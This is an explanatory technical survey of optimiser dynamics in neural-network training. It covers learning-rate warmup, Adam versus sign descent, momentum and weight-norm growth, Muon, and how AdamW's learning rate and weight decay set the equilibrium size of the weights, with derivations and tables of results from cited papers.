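To test whether inflated steps do harm, Kosson and colleagues trained GPT-2, a transformer language model with 124 million parameters, for 5,000 steps on web text. Each batch held 480 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). They used AdamW with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and λ = 0.1. The learning rate rose linearly during a warmup lasting 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20% of the run. It then stayed at its peak until halfway through the run and fell linearly over the second half, so a longer warmup changed neither the peak nor the decay. They repeated the comparison at a range of peak learning rates.

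Even a warmup of 2%, or 100 steps, clearly improved the final loss. Runs without warmup learned faster at first but soon fell behind and never caught up. Training them a little longer would not have closed the gap. The loss varied by around 0.05 between random seeds, but the ranking of the runs stayed the same.

The team then looked for what made the early updates harmful by building optimisers that each removed one suspected cause.

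The first possible explanation for warmup's benefit was the inflated update norm. LionA, a variant of the sign-based optimiser Lion, gives every update the same norm by using the sign of the running average instead of Adam's division. Warmup helped LionA less than it helped AdamW, but it still clearly helped.

The second was the small size of the initial weight matrices. An update with an RMS of 0.001, at right angles to a weight vector with an RMS of 0.02, turns the vector by 2.9 degrees. If the vector were twice as long, the same update would turn it by 1.4 degrees. The angle matters because normalisation layers often cancel out the length of a weight vector, so only its direction affects the output. Weights that start small and grow later therefore turn fastest at the start. LionAR makes each update proportional to the length of the weight vector it changes, and resets that length to its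 starting value after every step. It trained well over a wider range of learning rates and narrowed the gap further, but the runs with warmup still did better.

How much an update changes a layer's outputs also depends on how similar the gradients from different examples are, which can't be measured from the weights alone. Early in training these gradients are similar, perhaps because the model has the same simple things to learn from every example. An update built from similar gradients changes the layer's outputs in the same way for every example, whereas the effects of unrelated gradients mostly cancel. For a wide layer and an update of fixed size, a formula derived by Kosson and colleagues implies that the outputs change √B times as much when the gradients fully agree as when they are unrelated, where B is the number of examples in the batch. With B = 480, that is a factor of about 22.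 The derivation treats the noise in each gradient as independent of the other examples, so the true factor may differ.

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how well the single gradients agree. It is the squared norm of the average gradient divided by the average squared norm of the single gradients' deviations from it. The formula predicts trouble when this ratio exceeds about 1/B. The ratio started very high and fell over time, but remained above 1/480 for most of the run. The last rows of the table show that two remedies on top of LionAR removed the need for warmup.

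| Optimiser | What it controls | Benefit of warmup |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Each weight's step, through division by √v̂ | Large |
| LionA | The norm of the whole update | Smaller, but clear |
| LionAR | The angular update | Smaller again |
| LionAR, scaled by the measured signal-to-noise ratio | Roughly, the change in each layer's outputs | None, but slightly worse loss overall |
| LionAR with a momentum coefficient of 0.98 | The angular update, with each gradient spread over more steps | None |

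(The last version also used a look-ahead form of momentum and smaller early steps, but these added little. The same changes did not free LionA from needing warmup, so controlling the angle was necessary too.)

The results held on a second text dataset. LionAR alone was enough in two Llama-style models, with 124 and 209 million parameters, so the correlated gradients may matter less in some architectures. All of these models are small, and Kosson and colleagues still recommend a short warmup in practice.

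### Why the damage can last

Kosson and colleagues investigated why a few oversized steps would hurt a model thousands of steps later, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where they could do many runs. They multiplied the learning rate by 8 or 128 for the first five epochs and then trained normally for another 200.

Final accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.5% and 88.2%, and even 800 epochs of training did not restore it. The drop was accompanied by dead units, which output zero for every input and so receive no gradient that could revive them. ResNet-20 is prone to this because its units use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Replacing ReLU with a "leaky" version, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead, kept accuracy above 91%. Freezing the biases, the constants each layer adds to its results, during the first epochs kept accuracy at 92% or higher at every learning rate.

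Steps of the same size in random directions did less damage than steps along the real gradients, so step size alone did not cause the damage. The stable rank of the weights hardly differed between most runs, which makes it a poor indicator of this damage. The dead units may not explain the gap in GPT-2, because its activation function is smoother and does not cut off negative values so completely.

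### What researchers have found about warmup since

Laing and Orvieto tested bias correction by removing it from Adam when training language models with 160 million parameters. With 10% warmup, the best final perplexity was the same with and without the correction. At a constant learning rate, the correction made the best result slightly worse when β₁ = β₂ = 0.95, but it helped when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

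The reason is that the two corrections multiply the uncorrected step by

√(1−β₂ᵗ)/(1−β₁ᵗ)

At step 1 the bias-correction factor is 4.5 for the first pair of values and 0.32 for the second, where it then takes thousands of steps to approach 1. Laing and Orvieto describe that slow rise as a built-in warmup. It is a warmup only relative to uncorrected Adam, whose steps would start too large, because with a constant gradient the corrected step is η throughout. Laing and Orvieto's results fit the idea that inflated early steps are harmful, and suggest that an ordinary warmup is enough to neutralise them.

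The third cause has held up in larger models. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured how closely weight updates line up with a layer's inputs in Llama-style models of up to about a billion parameters. The alignment was high at the very start of training but dropped quickly. μP, a popular recipe, assumes that it stays high. The recipe lowers Adam's learning rate in wider networks so that a rate tuned on a small model also suits a large one. Because the alignment drops, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues argue that these lower learning rates help mainly by acting as an extra warmup.

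An explicit warmup could largely replace μP, but a linear warmup over half of the run was not enough. Adding a second factor that started at one-sixteenth and grew exponentially worked, though it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A linear schedule may rise too fast in the first steps, before the alignment has dropped. Some ordinary warmup seems necessary even with μP. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warmups of 1 to 5% gave results too noisy to carry a learning rate from one width to another, and 10% was noticeably better.

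The newest results are harder to explain by oversized early steps. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) varied the peak learning rate and warmup length in Llama-style models with 60 to 350 million parameters. Runs with low peak rates needed little or no warmup. But the best 128,000-step runs combined high peak rates with warmups of 30,000 to 50,000 steps, or 23 to 39% of training. Some runs with these long warmups started out behind runs with shorter ones and overtook them only after both warmups had ended, even though neither run was unstable.

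In runs of a million steps, the best length depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Peak learning rate | Loss with 1,000 steps of warmup | Loss with 10% warmup | Loss with the length predicted from short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 | 3.311 (800 steps) |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 | 3.338 (126,000 steps) |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 | 3.303 (451,000 steps) |

The inflation from bias correction is gone by about step 50, so it cannot explain why a warmup of 451,000 steps beats one of 1,000. Several groups look for another explanation in the curvature of the loss, including Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) and Liu, Ge and colleagues in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025).

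Kosson and colleagues expected larger batches to need more warmup, because correlated gradients do more damage in larger batches. Topollai and Choromanska found that smaller batches needed a longer warmup to prevent training from failing. The two claims may be compatible, since the shortest warmup that prevented failure was often far shorter than the one that gave the lowest loss, and practitioners usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size.

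Changing the optimiser does not clearly remove the need for warmup either. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues suggest that Muon needs less warmup because its updates stay poorly aligned with the inputs throughout training, but Topollai and Choromanska found the same trade-off between early and late progress with Muon.

### How far Adam resembles sign descent

Adam's first step is almost exactly sign descent, but the resemblance weakens as soon as the gradients differ from step to step. Balles and Hennig (2018) showed this with a lemma, restated in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2025), that Adam's step is a sign step multiplied by the size of the average past gradient and divided by the RMS of past gradients.

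The formula is simplest when β₁ = β₂, because m̂ and v̂ then weight the past gradients identically. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so v̂ = m̂² + s², where s² is the weighted variance of the past gradients. Ignoring ε, the size of Adam's step becomes

η / √(1 + s²/m̂²)

At step 1 there is only one gradient, so s is zero and the step is η. If the gradients vary by as much as their average, so that s = |m̂|, the step is 0.71η. If they vary three times as much, the step is 0.32η. Sign descent would move the weight by η in every case.

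After the first step, Adam therefore moves the weights by less equal amounts. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves further than one whose gradients fluctuate, whatever the scale of the gradients.

Does this difference affect training? *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) separately tuned several optimisers, including Signum, on a language model with 160 million parameters. Signum takes the sign of the running average of gradients, so it always moves each weight by η.

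| Optimiser | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 |
| Signum | 23.23 |
| Sign descent without momentum | 36.78 |
| SGD with momentum and a cap on the gradient's norm | 37.76 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 |

Signum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam, or about 91% measured from the stronger version of SGD. The remaining gap still represents a lot of training, because Adam reached Signum's final result with three-quarters as much. Plain sign descent does little better than capped SGD, so sign descent is a poor description of Adam unless it includes momentum.

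Zhao and colleagues found more support for the sign picture. In models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, Signum and Adam performed comparably, and they behaved most alike when β₁ = β₂. The length of the training passages may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used 512 tokens, and when Orvieto and Gower shortened their passages from 2,048 tokens to 512, Adam's lead shrank from 1.4 points of perplexity to about 0.7. Neither team compared the weights that the optimisers produced.

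Adam can also differ from sign descent when there is no noise. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved this in *Watch Your Step* for a class of networks without biases, trained to sort examples into two groups using all the data at every step. Adam ends up behaving like sign descent if the learning rate falls quickly enough. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, however, the relative sizes of Adam's divisors √v̂ settle at values that depend on the history of the run. Adam then behaves more like gradient descent with a separate fixed learning rate for each weight, and the direction in which the weights finally grow can depend on their starting values. The proof applies to the limit of very long training, after the network classifies every example correctly.

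## Why does momentum speed up early weight changes and then level off?

The weights in Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 runs, which used SGD with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, moved fast at first and then slowed progressively. Momentum can produce this pattern in two ways. First, the velocity builds up from zero and levels off after about 50 steps. Second, momentum lengthens the weight vectors of many networks, and a longer vector turns less with each update. This second effect can take thousands of steps to matter.

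### How the velocity builds up

Suppose the gradient has the same value g at every step. The velocity is g after one step, (1 + β)g after two and (1 + β + β²)g after three. This is a geometric series, so

uₜ = g (1 − βᵗ)/(1 − β)

As t grows, βᵗ approaches zero and the velocity approaches its limit, g/(1 − β). *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by comparing runs at the same effective learning rate, η/(1 − β). The table compares momentum with plain SGD for β = 0.9.

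| Step | Step size, relative to plain SGD at the same η | Share of the ceiling | Total distance, relative to plain SGD at 10η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 65% | 41% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 88% | 60% |
| 44 | 9.9 | 99% | 80% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100% | 91% |

Momentum makes early weight changes up to ten times faster than plain SGD does at the same learning rate. Compared with plain SGD at the same effective learning rate, however, momentum starts slowly and ends up about nine steps behind, which is less than 1% of the distance after 1,000 steps.

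With a larger β, the velocity has a higher ceiling and takes longer to reach it. With β = 0.99, the ceiling is 100, and the velocity needs 459 steps to get within 1% of it.

Real gradients change from step to step, which lowers the ceiling because the terms in the sum partly cancel:

| Behaviour of the gradient | Eventual step size for β = 0.9, relative to plain SGD at the same η |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 |
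| Varies at random around zero, with no relation between steps | 2.3 |
| Flips its sign at every step | 0.53 |

Momentum amplifies movement in directions where successive gradients agree and damps it where they alternate in sign. A shrinking gradient keeps the velocity below the limit it would approach if the gradient stayed constant. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and a gradient that falls by 5% at every step, the velocity peaks at 5.2 times the first gradient around step 13 and then declines.

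With β = 0.9, momentum's build-up is essentially over by step 50. It may contribute to the rapid changes that Frankle and colleagues saw at the very start, but it cannot explain why the weights changed more slowly after step 500.

### How momentum lengthens the weights

Weights are scale-invariant if a normalisation layer cancels out the effect of their length. *AdamP* (Heo, Chun and colleagues, 2020) reports that such weights make up 95.5% of the parameters in ResNet-18, an image classifier.

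For scale-invariant weights θ, the loss L satisfies L(cθ) = L(θ) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c to 1 gives

θ · ∇L(θ) = 0

The gradient is therefore at right angles to the weights. A step of plain gradient descent is at right angles too, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the new length:

‖θₜ‖² = ‖θₜ₋₁‖² + η²‖gₜ‖²

The norm can only grow, because no step points back towards zero.

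With momentum, the velocity still contains old gradients. Each was at right angles to the weights when it was computed, but the weights have moved since. Suppose the first step takes a weight vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). If the next gradient is zero, the velocity still moves the weights by nine-tenths of the previous step, to (1, 0.19). This second step points partly outwards from (1, 0.1), so it raises the squared norm to 1.036, compared with 1.018 for a step of the same length at right angles.

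Heo and colleagues worked out the general rule. The squared norm after a momentum step is

‖θₜ‖² = ‖θₜ₋₁‖² + η²‖uₜ‖² − 2η θₜ₋₁·uₜ

The velocity uₜ is βuₜ₋₁ + gₜ, and the new gradient gₜ is at right angles to θₜ₋₁, so only the old velocity contributes to the last term. Substituting θₜ₋₁ = θₜ₋₂ − ηuₜ₋₁ gives

θₜ₋₁·uₜ = β θₜ₋₁·uₜ₋₁ = β θₜ₋₂·uₜ₋₁ − βη‖uₜ₋₁‖²

The same substitution works for θₜ₋₂·uₜ₋₁ and so on back to the first step, where the product is zero. The result is

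‖θₜ‖² = ‖θₜ₋₁‖² + η²‖uₜ‖² + 2η²(β‖uₜ₋₁‖² + β²‖uₜ₋₂‖² + … + βᵗ⁻¹‖u₁‖²)

The term in brackets is the extra growth from momentum, and it is never negative. Over a long run, each squared update counts once when it happens and 2(β + β² + …) = 2β/(1 − β) times afterwards. Momentum therefore multiplies the total growth of the squared norm by

1 + 2β/(1 − β)

which is 19 for β = 0.9. This limit assumes that the runs with and without momentum have updates of equal norm at every step, and that the squared norms add up to a finite total. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-norm assumption is strong and present the limit as an illustration.

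### Why longer weights turn more slowly

As in the warmup experiments, doubling the norm of the weights halves the angular update from a step of fixed length. For a scale-invariant loss, doubling the norm also halves the gradient. This halves the length of SGD's step, so its angular update falls to a quarter. Adam's division cancels most of the change in gradient size, so its angular update falls only to about half.

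This makes the growth of the norm slow itself down. If nothing else changes and there is no weight decay, the norm under SGD grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of steps. If it takes 1,000 steps to double, it takes another 16,000 to double again. Under Adam it grows roughly as the square root. Either curve rises quickly and then flattens, even though the learning rate is constant and the velocity stopped building up long before. (With weight decay, the norm can settle at a true plateau.)

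### What happens when the outward part is removed

To measure the effect, Heo and colleagues built versions of SGD and Adam, called SGDP and AdamP, that remove the part of each update running along the weight vector. This doesn't change which way the weights turn, only how far. They trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, with β = 0.9. These are the results without weight decay:

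| Optimiser | Norm at the first epoch | Norm at the last epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.35 | 4.34 | 67.9% |
| SGDP | 1.25 | 2.10 | 70.2% |
| AdamW | 1.70 | 10.41 | 68.4% |
| AdamP | 1.29 | 3.02 | 70.6% |

The outward part clearly increases the weight norm, but most of the difference under SGD develops late. An epoch here is about 5,000 steps. At the first epoch, SGD's norm was only 8% above SGDP's, while the gap between AdamW and AdamP was already 32%.

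The growth ratios also fall short of the theoretical factor of 19. Between the first and last epochs, the squared norm grew about 6 times as much under SGD as under SGDP, and 14 times as much under AdamW as under AdamP. The equal-norm assumption probably explains much of the shortfall. SGDP keeps the weights shorter, so they receive larger gradients and grow faster than they would if their norm matched SGD's. Adam's updates depend less on gradient size, which is consistent with the AdamW ratio being closer to 19.

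Ordinary weight decay removed most of the harm. With a decay of 0.0001, SGD's norm fell slightly during training, from 1.21 to 1.02, and its accuracy rose to 70.4%. The best SGDP run reached 70.6%. Removing the outward part therefore helps mainly by making the result depend less on choosing the right weight decay.

In a separate test without weight decay, Heo and colleagues varied β from 0.5 to 0.975. Over that range, the final norm under SGD rose only from 7.60 to 8.73, whereas the theoretical growth factor rises from 3 to 79. Under SGDP, the final norm fell from 6.88 to 6.14 as β increased. The outward part therefore mattered more at high β, as the theory predicts, but the formula greatly overstates how much the final norm depends on β.

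### What remains once the step size is matched

The factor of 19 comes from comparing updates of equal length. But at the same learning rate η, momentum usually makes the updates longer, so it is fairer to compare momentum with plain SGD at the same effective learning rate.

The answer is simple when the gradients are equally large but unrelated from step to step. The table gives the results for scale-invariant weights and β = 0.9, relative to plain SGD at learning rate η:

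| Method | Squared length of each step | Factor from the outward part | Growth of the squared norm per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD at η | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Momentum at η | 5.3 | 19 | 100 |
| Plain SGD at 10η | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Once the velocity has built up, momentum increases the weight norm exactly as fast as plain SGD at ten times the learning rate. Its steps are shorter than those of SGD at that higher rate, but successive steps point in similar directions, so they add up. In this case, the extra norm growth comes entirely from a higher effective learning rate.

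*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to explain why averaging out noise need not help. At the same effective learning rate, momentum with β = 0.9 makes the path smoother by cutting the variance of each step to one-nineteenth of plain SGD's. But it also carries each gradient's noise into later steps, so the final weights have nearly the same distribution. If the velocity starts at its typical size, their variance falls short of plain SGD's by at most about 9.5 steps' worth, which is less than 1% after 1,000 steps.

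They then proved a more general result for smooth losses with noisy gradients. Take any smooth function of the weights that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the squared norm. Its expected value under SGD with momentum differs from its expected value under plain SGD by at most a constant times

√(effective learning rate / (1 − β))

The bound holds over a number of steps proportional to 1 divided by the effective learning rate. It covers many weight statistics as well as the loss, but it guarantees close agreement only when the effective learning rate is small, and weakens as β approaches 1. In the ResNet-20 runs of Frankle and colleagues, the effective learning rate was 1.0, too high for the theorem to guarantee much. A second theorem covers much longer runs that have already reached a connected set of minima. As the learning rate goes to zero, both methods drift along this set in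 the same way, so momentum adds no implicit bias there.

Fu and colleagues found where this equivalence stops holding in practice. They trained VGG13-BN, an image classifier with normalisation layers, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with constant learning rates and β of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. When they plotted final training loss against effective learning rate, the three curves coincided at low rates. Above a threshold, the curves for lower β separated from the others one after another, and the runs with more momentum reached a lower loss.

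They repeated the test with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 images, scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Momentum's advantage grew with batch size. The same agreement followed by separation appeared in other architectures and on other datasets, including a small transformer trained on WikiText-2, although the threshold varied considerably. This pattern was also consistent with earlier fine-tuning experiments in *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2020), where runs with the same effective learning rate had similar loss curves.

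These results explain an apparent contradiction in earlier work, where momentum helped at low learning rates and hurt at high ones. Those comparisons held η fixed, so the runs with momentum had a higher effective learning rate, which helps when η is too low and hurts when it is already high enough.

The same problem affects comparisons of the weights themselves. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.1, with and without momentum of 0.9. They measured the average cosine similarity between the weights at different epochs, which is 1 if the weights never change direction. It was 0.76 with momentum and 0.90 without, and accuracy was about 76% with momentum and 72.6% without. The weights turned further with momentum, but the effective learning rate was also ten times higher, so the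 experiment can't show whether the difference came from momentum itself or from the higher effective learning rate.

When Wang and colleagues matched the effective learning rates of SGD with and without momentum, most of the difference in performance disappeared. They found the best learning rate for ResNet-50 with momentum, then trained it with plain SGD at ten times that rate. The two methods performed comparably with batches of 1,024 images or fewer, but momentum did clearly better with larger batches. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on five tasks, the two methods' average scores differed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

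A further test suggests why large batches are different. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 in a setting where momentum had a clear advantage. They then replaced each step with several smaller ones and increased the gradient noise, which kept the total effect of the noise about the same but reduced the effect of the loss's curvature. As the steps became smaller, momentum's advantage disappeared, so it probably came from handling curvature rather than averaging out noise. Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with full-batch training on 5,000 images. At a high effective learning rate, the loss curves with and without momentum matched for the first few epochs and separated when plain gradient descent started to oscillate.

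In SGD, momentum affects the weights early in training mainly by making the steps larger. It also causes a short delay at the start, smooths the path and, most importantly, allows effective learning rates at which plain SGD would oscillate. However, Fu and colleagues compared losses, and Wang and colleagues compared performance. The evidence that weight statistics match with and without momentum is the theorem, which applies to small learning rates.

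### Momentum inside Adam

Adam's first step under a constant gradient is already η because of bias correction, so there is no velocity build-up. Fu and colleagues therefore treat η as Adam's effective learning rate. In a small full-batch test, they again found that the curves for β₁ = 0, 0.5 and 0.9 matched at low learning rates and separated at high ones.

Norm growth is more complicated with Adam, because its steps are not generally at right angles to the weights, even without momentum. For example, the gradient (1, −2) is at right angles to the weights (2, 1), but its sign, (1, −1), is not. Adam's division can therefore push weights inwards or outwards by itself. AdamP removes this inward or outward part of the step along with the part due to momentum, so the large gap between AdamW and AdamP can't all be attributed to momentum.

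*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) models how β₁ affects the growth of the weight norm, assuming that the gradients are pure noise and that v has settled at the right value. In this model, raising β₁ from 0 to 0.9 divides the squared length of each step by 19, but it also makes successive steps more similar, which multiplies the growth of the squared norm by 19. These effects cancel, so β₁ should make little difference to how fast the norm grows over a long run. However, early gradients are far from pure noise, and the model does not describe the first steps.

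There is little direct evidence from language models. In a 130-million-parameter model, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports a final loss of 3.296 with β₁ = 0.8 and 3.299 with β₁ = 0.98, but the run used Muon for its main weight matrices, and β₁ affected only the remaining weights. The batch-size pattern does seem to extend to language models, since *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) finds that SGD works without momentum when batches are small.

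### Momentum inside Muon

Muon computes a velocity matrix and then orthogonalises it, which makes its singular values roughly equal. This discards the velocity's overall size, so the velocity's build-up does not affect the length of the steps.

Norm growth is a different matter. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) points out that Muon's updates have nearly equal norms when the learning rate is constant and there is no weight decay. This is close to the assumption behind Heo and colleagues' factor of 19. With Muon, momentum makes successive updates more alike without making each one shorter, so it should lengthen the weights even at the same learning rate. (The factor need not be 19, since orthogonalisation changes how similar the updates are.)

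*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that Muon's steps pushed the weights outwards, but less as the learning rate fell. Momentum may not be the only cause, because orthogonalisation can also tilt a step away from a right angle to the weights.

*Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests Muon with a second, much longer-lasting velocity. In a language model with 120 million parameters, the weight norm grew and the updates became smaller relative to the weights. The loss fell faster at first, but the advantage shrank to less than 0.01 by the end. Doubling the weight decay brought the norm back to normal but made the loss worse. Keeping each matrix at a fixed norm worked better. Part of the norm growth may simply come from longer steps, because the second velocity was added to Muon's usual update.

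*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the size of an update relative to the weights predicts the course of a language model's loss with high precision. This ratio is the "effective learning rate" of the title, not η/(1 − β). Language models are only approximately scale-invariant, so the ratio might have mattered less in them than in ResNets. Wen and colleagues held the norms of both weights and updates constant in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. At the largest size, AdamW would need 20 to 30% more data to match the loss Muon reached this way, and about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay.

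Momentum also changes the direction of Muon's updates. In *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, one with 350 million parameters, using three versions of Muon. The standard version applies momentum before orthogonalisation. It had a lower loss throughout training than a version that applied momentum after it or one without momentum. Orthogonalisation removes the velocity's size, so a larger velocity cannot explain why the standard version did better than the one without momentum.

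Li and colleagues argue that orthogonalisation gives every direction in the matrix equal strength, whether it carries a consistent signal or mostly noise. Averaging several gradients before this step weakens the noise and makes the strongest directions more reliable. They proved this for gradients made up of a persistent signal and random noise. They also checked it on real gradients from a partly trained model with its weights held fixed, and found that higher values of β suppressed the small singular values of the velocity more than the large ones.

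This is consistent with the finding that noise reduction hardly matters for SGD. SGD only adds gradients together, so noise averaged out of one step returns in later ones. Muon transforms the velocity before adding it to the weights, and averaging before that transformation gives a different result from averaging after it. The same reasoning may help explain why Signum did so much better than sign descent without momentum in Orvieto and Gower's comparison.

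Refining the momentum further has brought smaller gains. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) replaced Muon's velocity with a mixture of a fast and a slow velocity from step 1,000 onwards and reached the target loss at step 3,190, while the tuned baseline ran for 3,250 steps. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) tested the fast-and-slow design of Zhu and colleagues over 30,000 steps and found a final loss of 2.989, against 3.010 for standard Muon, with one run of each. Neither result shows how the weights differ. Li and colleagues measured the spectrum of the velocity, not the weights, so it remains unclear whether cleaner updates change the weights' spectrum in the first few thousand steps.

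## How do learning rate and weight decay set the size of the weights?

Without weight decay, a scale-invariant weight vector keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Weight decay shrinks the weights by more as they grow, so at some size the growth and the shrinkage cancel. The learning rate η affects both, because AdamW multiplies the update and the decay by it.

### Three terms in one AdamW step

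Write W for the weights of a matrix, laid out as one long vector, and u for Adam's update before the learning rate, m̂/(√v̂ + ε). One step is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηu − ηλWₜ₋₁

Taking the squared norm of both sides gives

‖Wₜ‖² − ‖Wₜ₋₁‖² ≈ −2η Wₜ₋₁·u + η²‖u‖² − 2ηλ‖Wₜ₋₁‖²

(The approximation leaves out two terms that contain both η² and λ, which are far too small to matter.)

The optimiser moves the weights by −ηu. The term −2ηW·u measures the alignment between the weights and this step, and is positive when the step points away from zero. The term η²‖u‖² is the squared length of the step, which adds to the norm whatever the step's direction. The last term is weight decay, which always reduces the norm.

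Suppose a single weight is 0.02 and its step is 0.0002, with a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 0.1. If the step points away from zero, alignment adds 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the squared weight, and if it points towards zero, alignment subtracts the same amount. The squared step adds 4 × 10⁻⁸, and decay removes 8 × 10⁻⁸. Across a whole matrix, the outward and inward steps mostly cancel, but a surplus of 1% in either direction would change the total squared weight as much as decay does.

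### Alignment dominates while the weights grow

Ding measured the three terms directly in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*. The public Pythia checkpoints do not include Adam's running averages, so Ding trained new models with the Pythia-70M architecture on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using four random seeds. The runs lasted 20,000 steps with β₁ = 0.9 and λ = 0.01. The learning rate peaked at 0.001 after 200 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to 0.0001.

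The table gives each term's share of the total when all three count as positive. It covers the feed-forward and attention-output matrices.

| Step | RMS weight | Alignment | Squared step | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.021 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.031 | 93.1% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 2,500 | 0.045 | 92.1% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.066 | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.084 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 17.5% |
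| 20,000 | 0.087 | 49.9% | 1.5% | 48.6% |

Alignment made up 88 to 94% of the total in all four seeds up to step 5,000. By step 20,000, alignment and decay nearly cancelled each other. A Llama-style model trained on the same data gave almost the same shares. Leaving out the 0.1% of weights that contributed most changed the alignment share by only 0.4 percentage points, so outliers do not explain the large share.

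Ding also varied the peak learning rate, η. The scale of the fitted Weibull curve, which is about 0.81 times the RMS weight, peaked at 0.031 for η = 0.0003, at 0.076 for η = 0.001 and at 0.187 for η = 0.003. Peak size grew roughly as η^0.78, so tripling the learning rate made the weights about 2.4 times larger. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but three points can't establish a power law, and the results come from one author's experiments on models of 70 million parameters.

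### Where the growth stops

Suppose that every gradient is pure noise, so that each weight takes a random walk. Adam spreads a gradient over many steps, but the portions (1−β₁)(1 + β₁ + β₁² + …) add up to 1. Once v has settled, each gradient therefore ends up moving a typical weight by η in a random direction. If we count that whole movement at once, the mean squared weight gains η² per step and loses a fraction 2ηλ to decay:

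new mean square = (1 − 2ηλ) × old mean square + η²

The gain and the loss are equal when the mean square is η/(2λ), which gives

RMS weight = √(η/(2λ))

The starting weights do not appear in this formula. The gap between the mean square and its final value shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ at every step, so after 1/(ηλ) steps only e⁻², or 14%, of it remains.

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the RMS weight settles at 0.07 after roughly 10,000 steps. Here is how it gets there from a start of 0.02, with a constant learning rate:

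| Step | RMS weight with λ = 0.1 | RMS weight without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.102 |
| 20,000 | 0.070 | 0.143 |

At step 1,000, weight decay has made the weights only 6% smaller than they would be without it. So the learning rate mostly determines how fast the weights grow in the first few thousand steps, and weight decay matters later, when it limits how large they get.

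The formula also explains why Ding's weights stopped growing when they did. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the steady state is 0.22, but reaching it would take about 100,000 steps, far more than Ding's runs lasted. The learning rate fell during training, which lowered the steady state to 0.07 at the final rate of 0.0001, slightly below the 0.087 that the weights had reached.

The exponent of 0.78 also fits this account. It lies between 1, the exponent for a random walk too short for decay to matter, where the distance covered is proportional to η, and 0.5, the exponent at the steady state, where size is proportional to √η. Running the recurrence above with Ding's schedule and a starting RMS of 0.02 gives an exponent of about 0.84 over the same three learning rates.

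Some researchers think the falling target does harm. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) holds η/λ constant by lowering λ in proportion to η. In a 124-million-parameter language model trained with Scion, an optimiser that normalises its updates, this kept the weight norm steadier and gave a final loss of 2.838 instead of 2.846. The change made little difference to accuracy in vision transformers.

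### Rotational equilibrium

Researchers worked out this balance for SGD before applying it to Adam. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* that the norm of scale-invariant weights converges under SGD with weight decay, provided that the gradient, rescaled to a weight vector of length 1, changes slowly in size. They also showed that the norm can settle long before training is nearly finished, while the weights are still changing direction. An earlier explanation was that the norm settles because training is almost over.

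Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the analysis to AdamW and other optimisers, and derived √(η/(2λ)) in the way shown above. Once the norm is steady, so is the typical angular update, which for AdamW is

√(2ηλ(1−β₁)/(1+β₁)) radians

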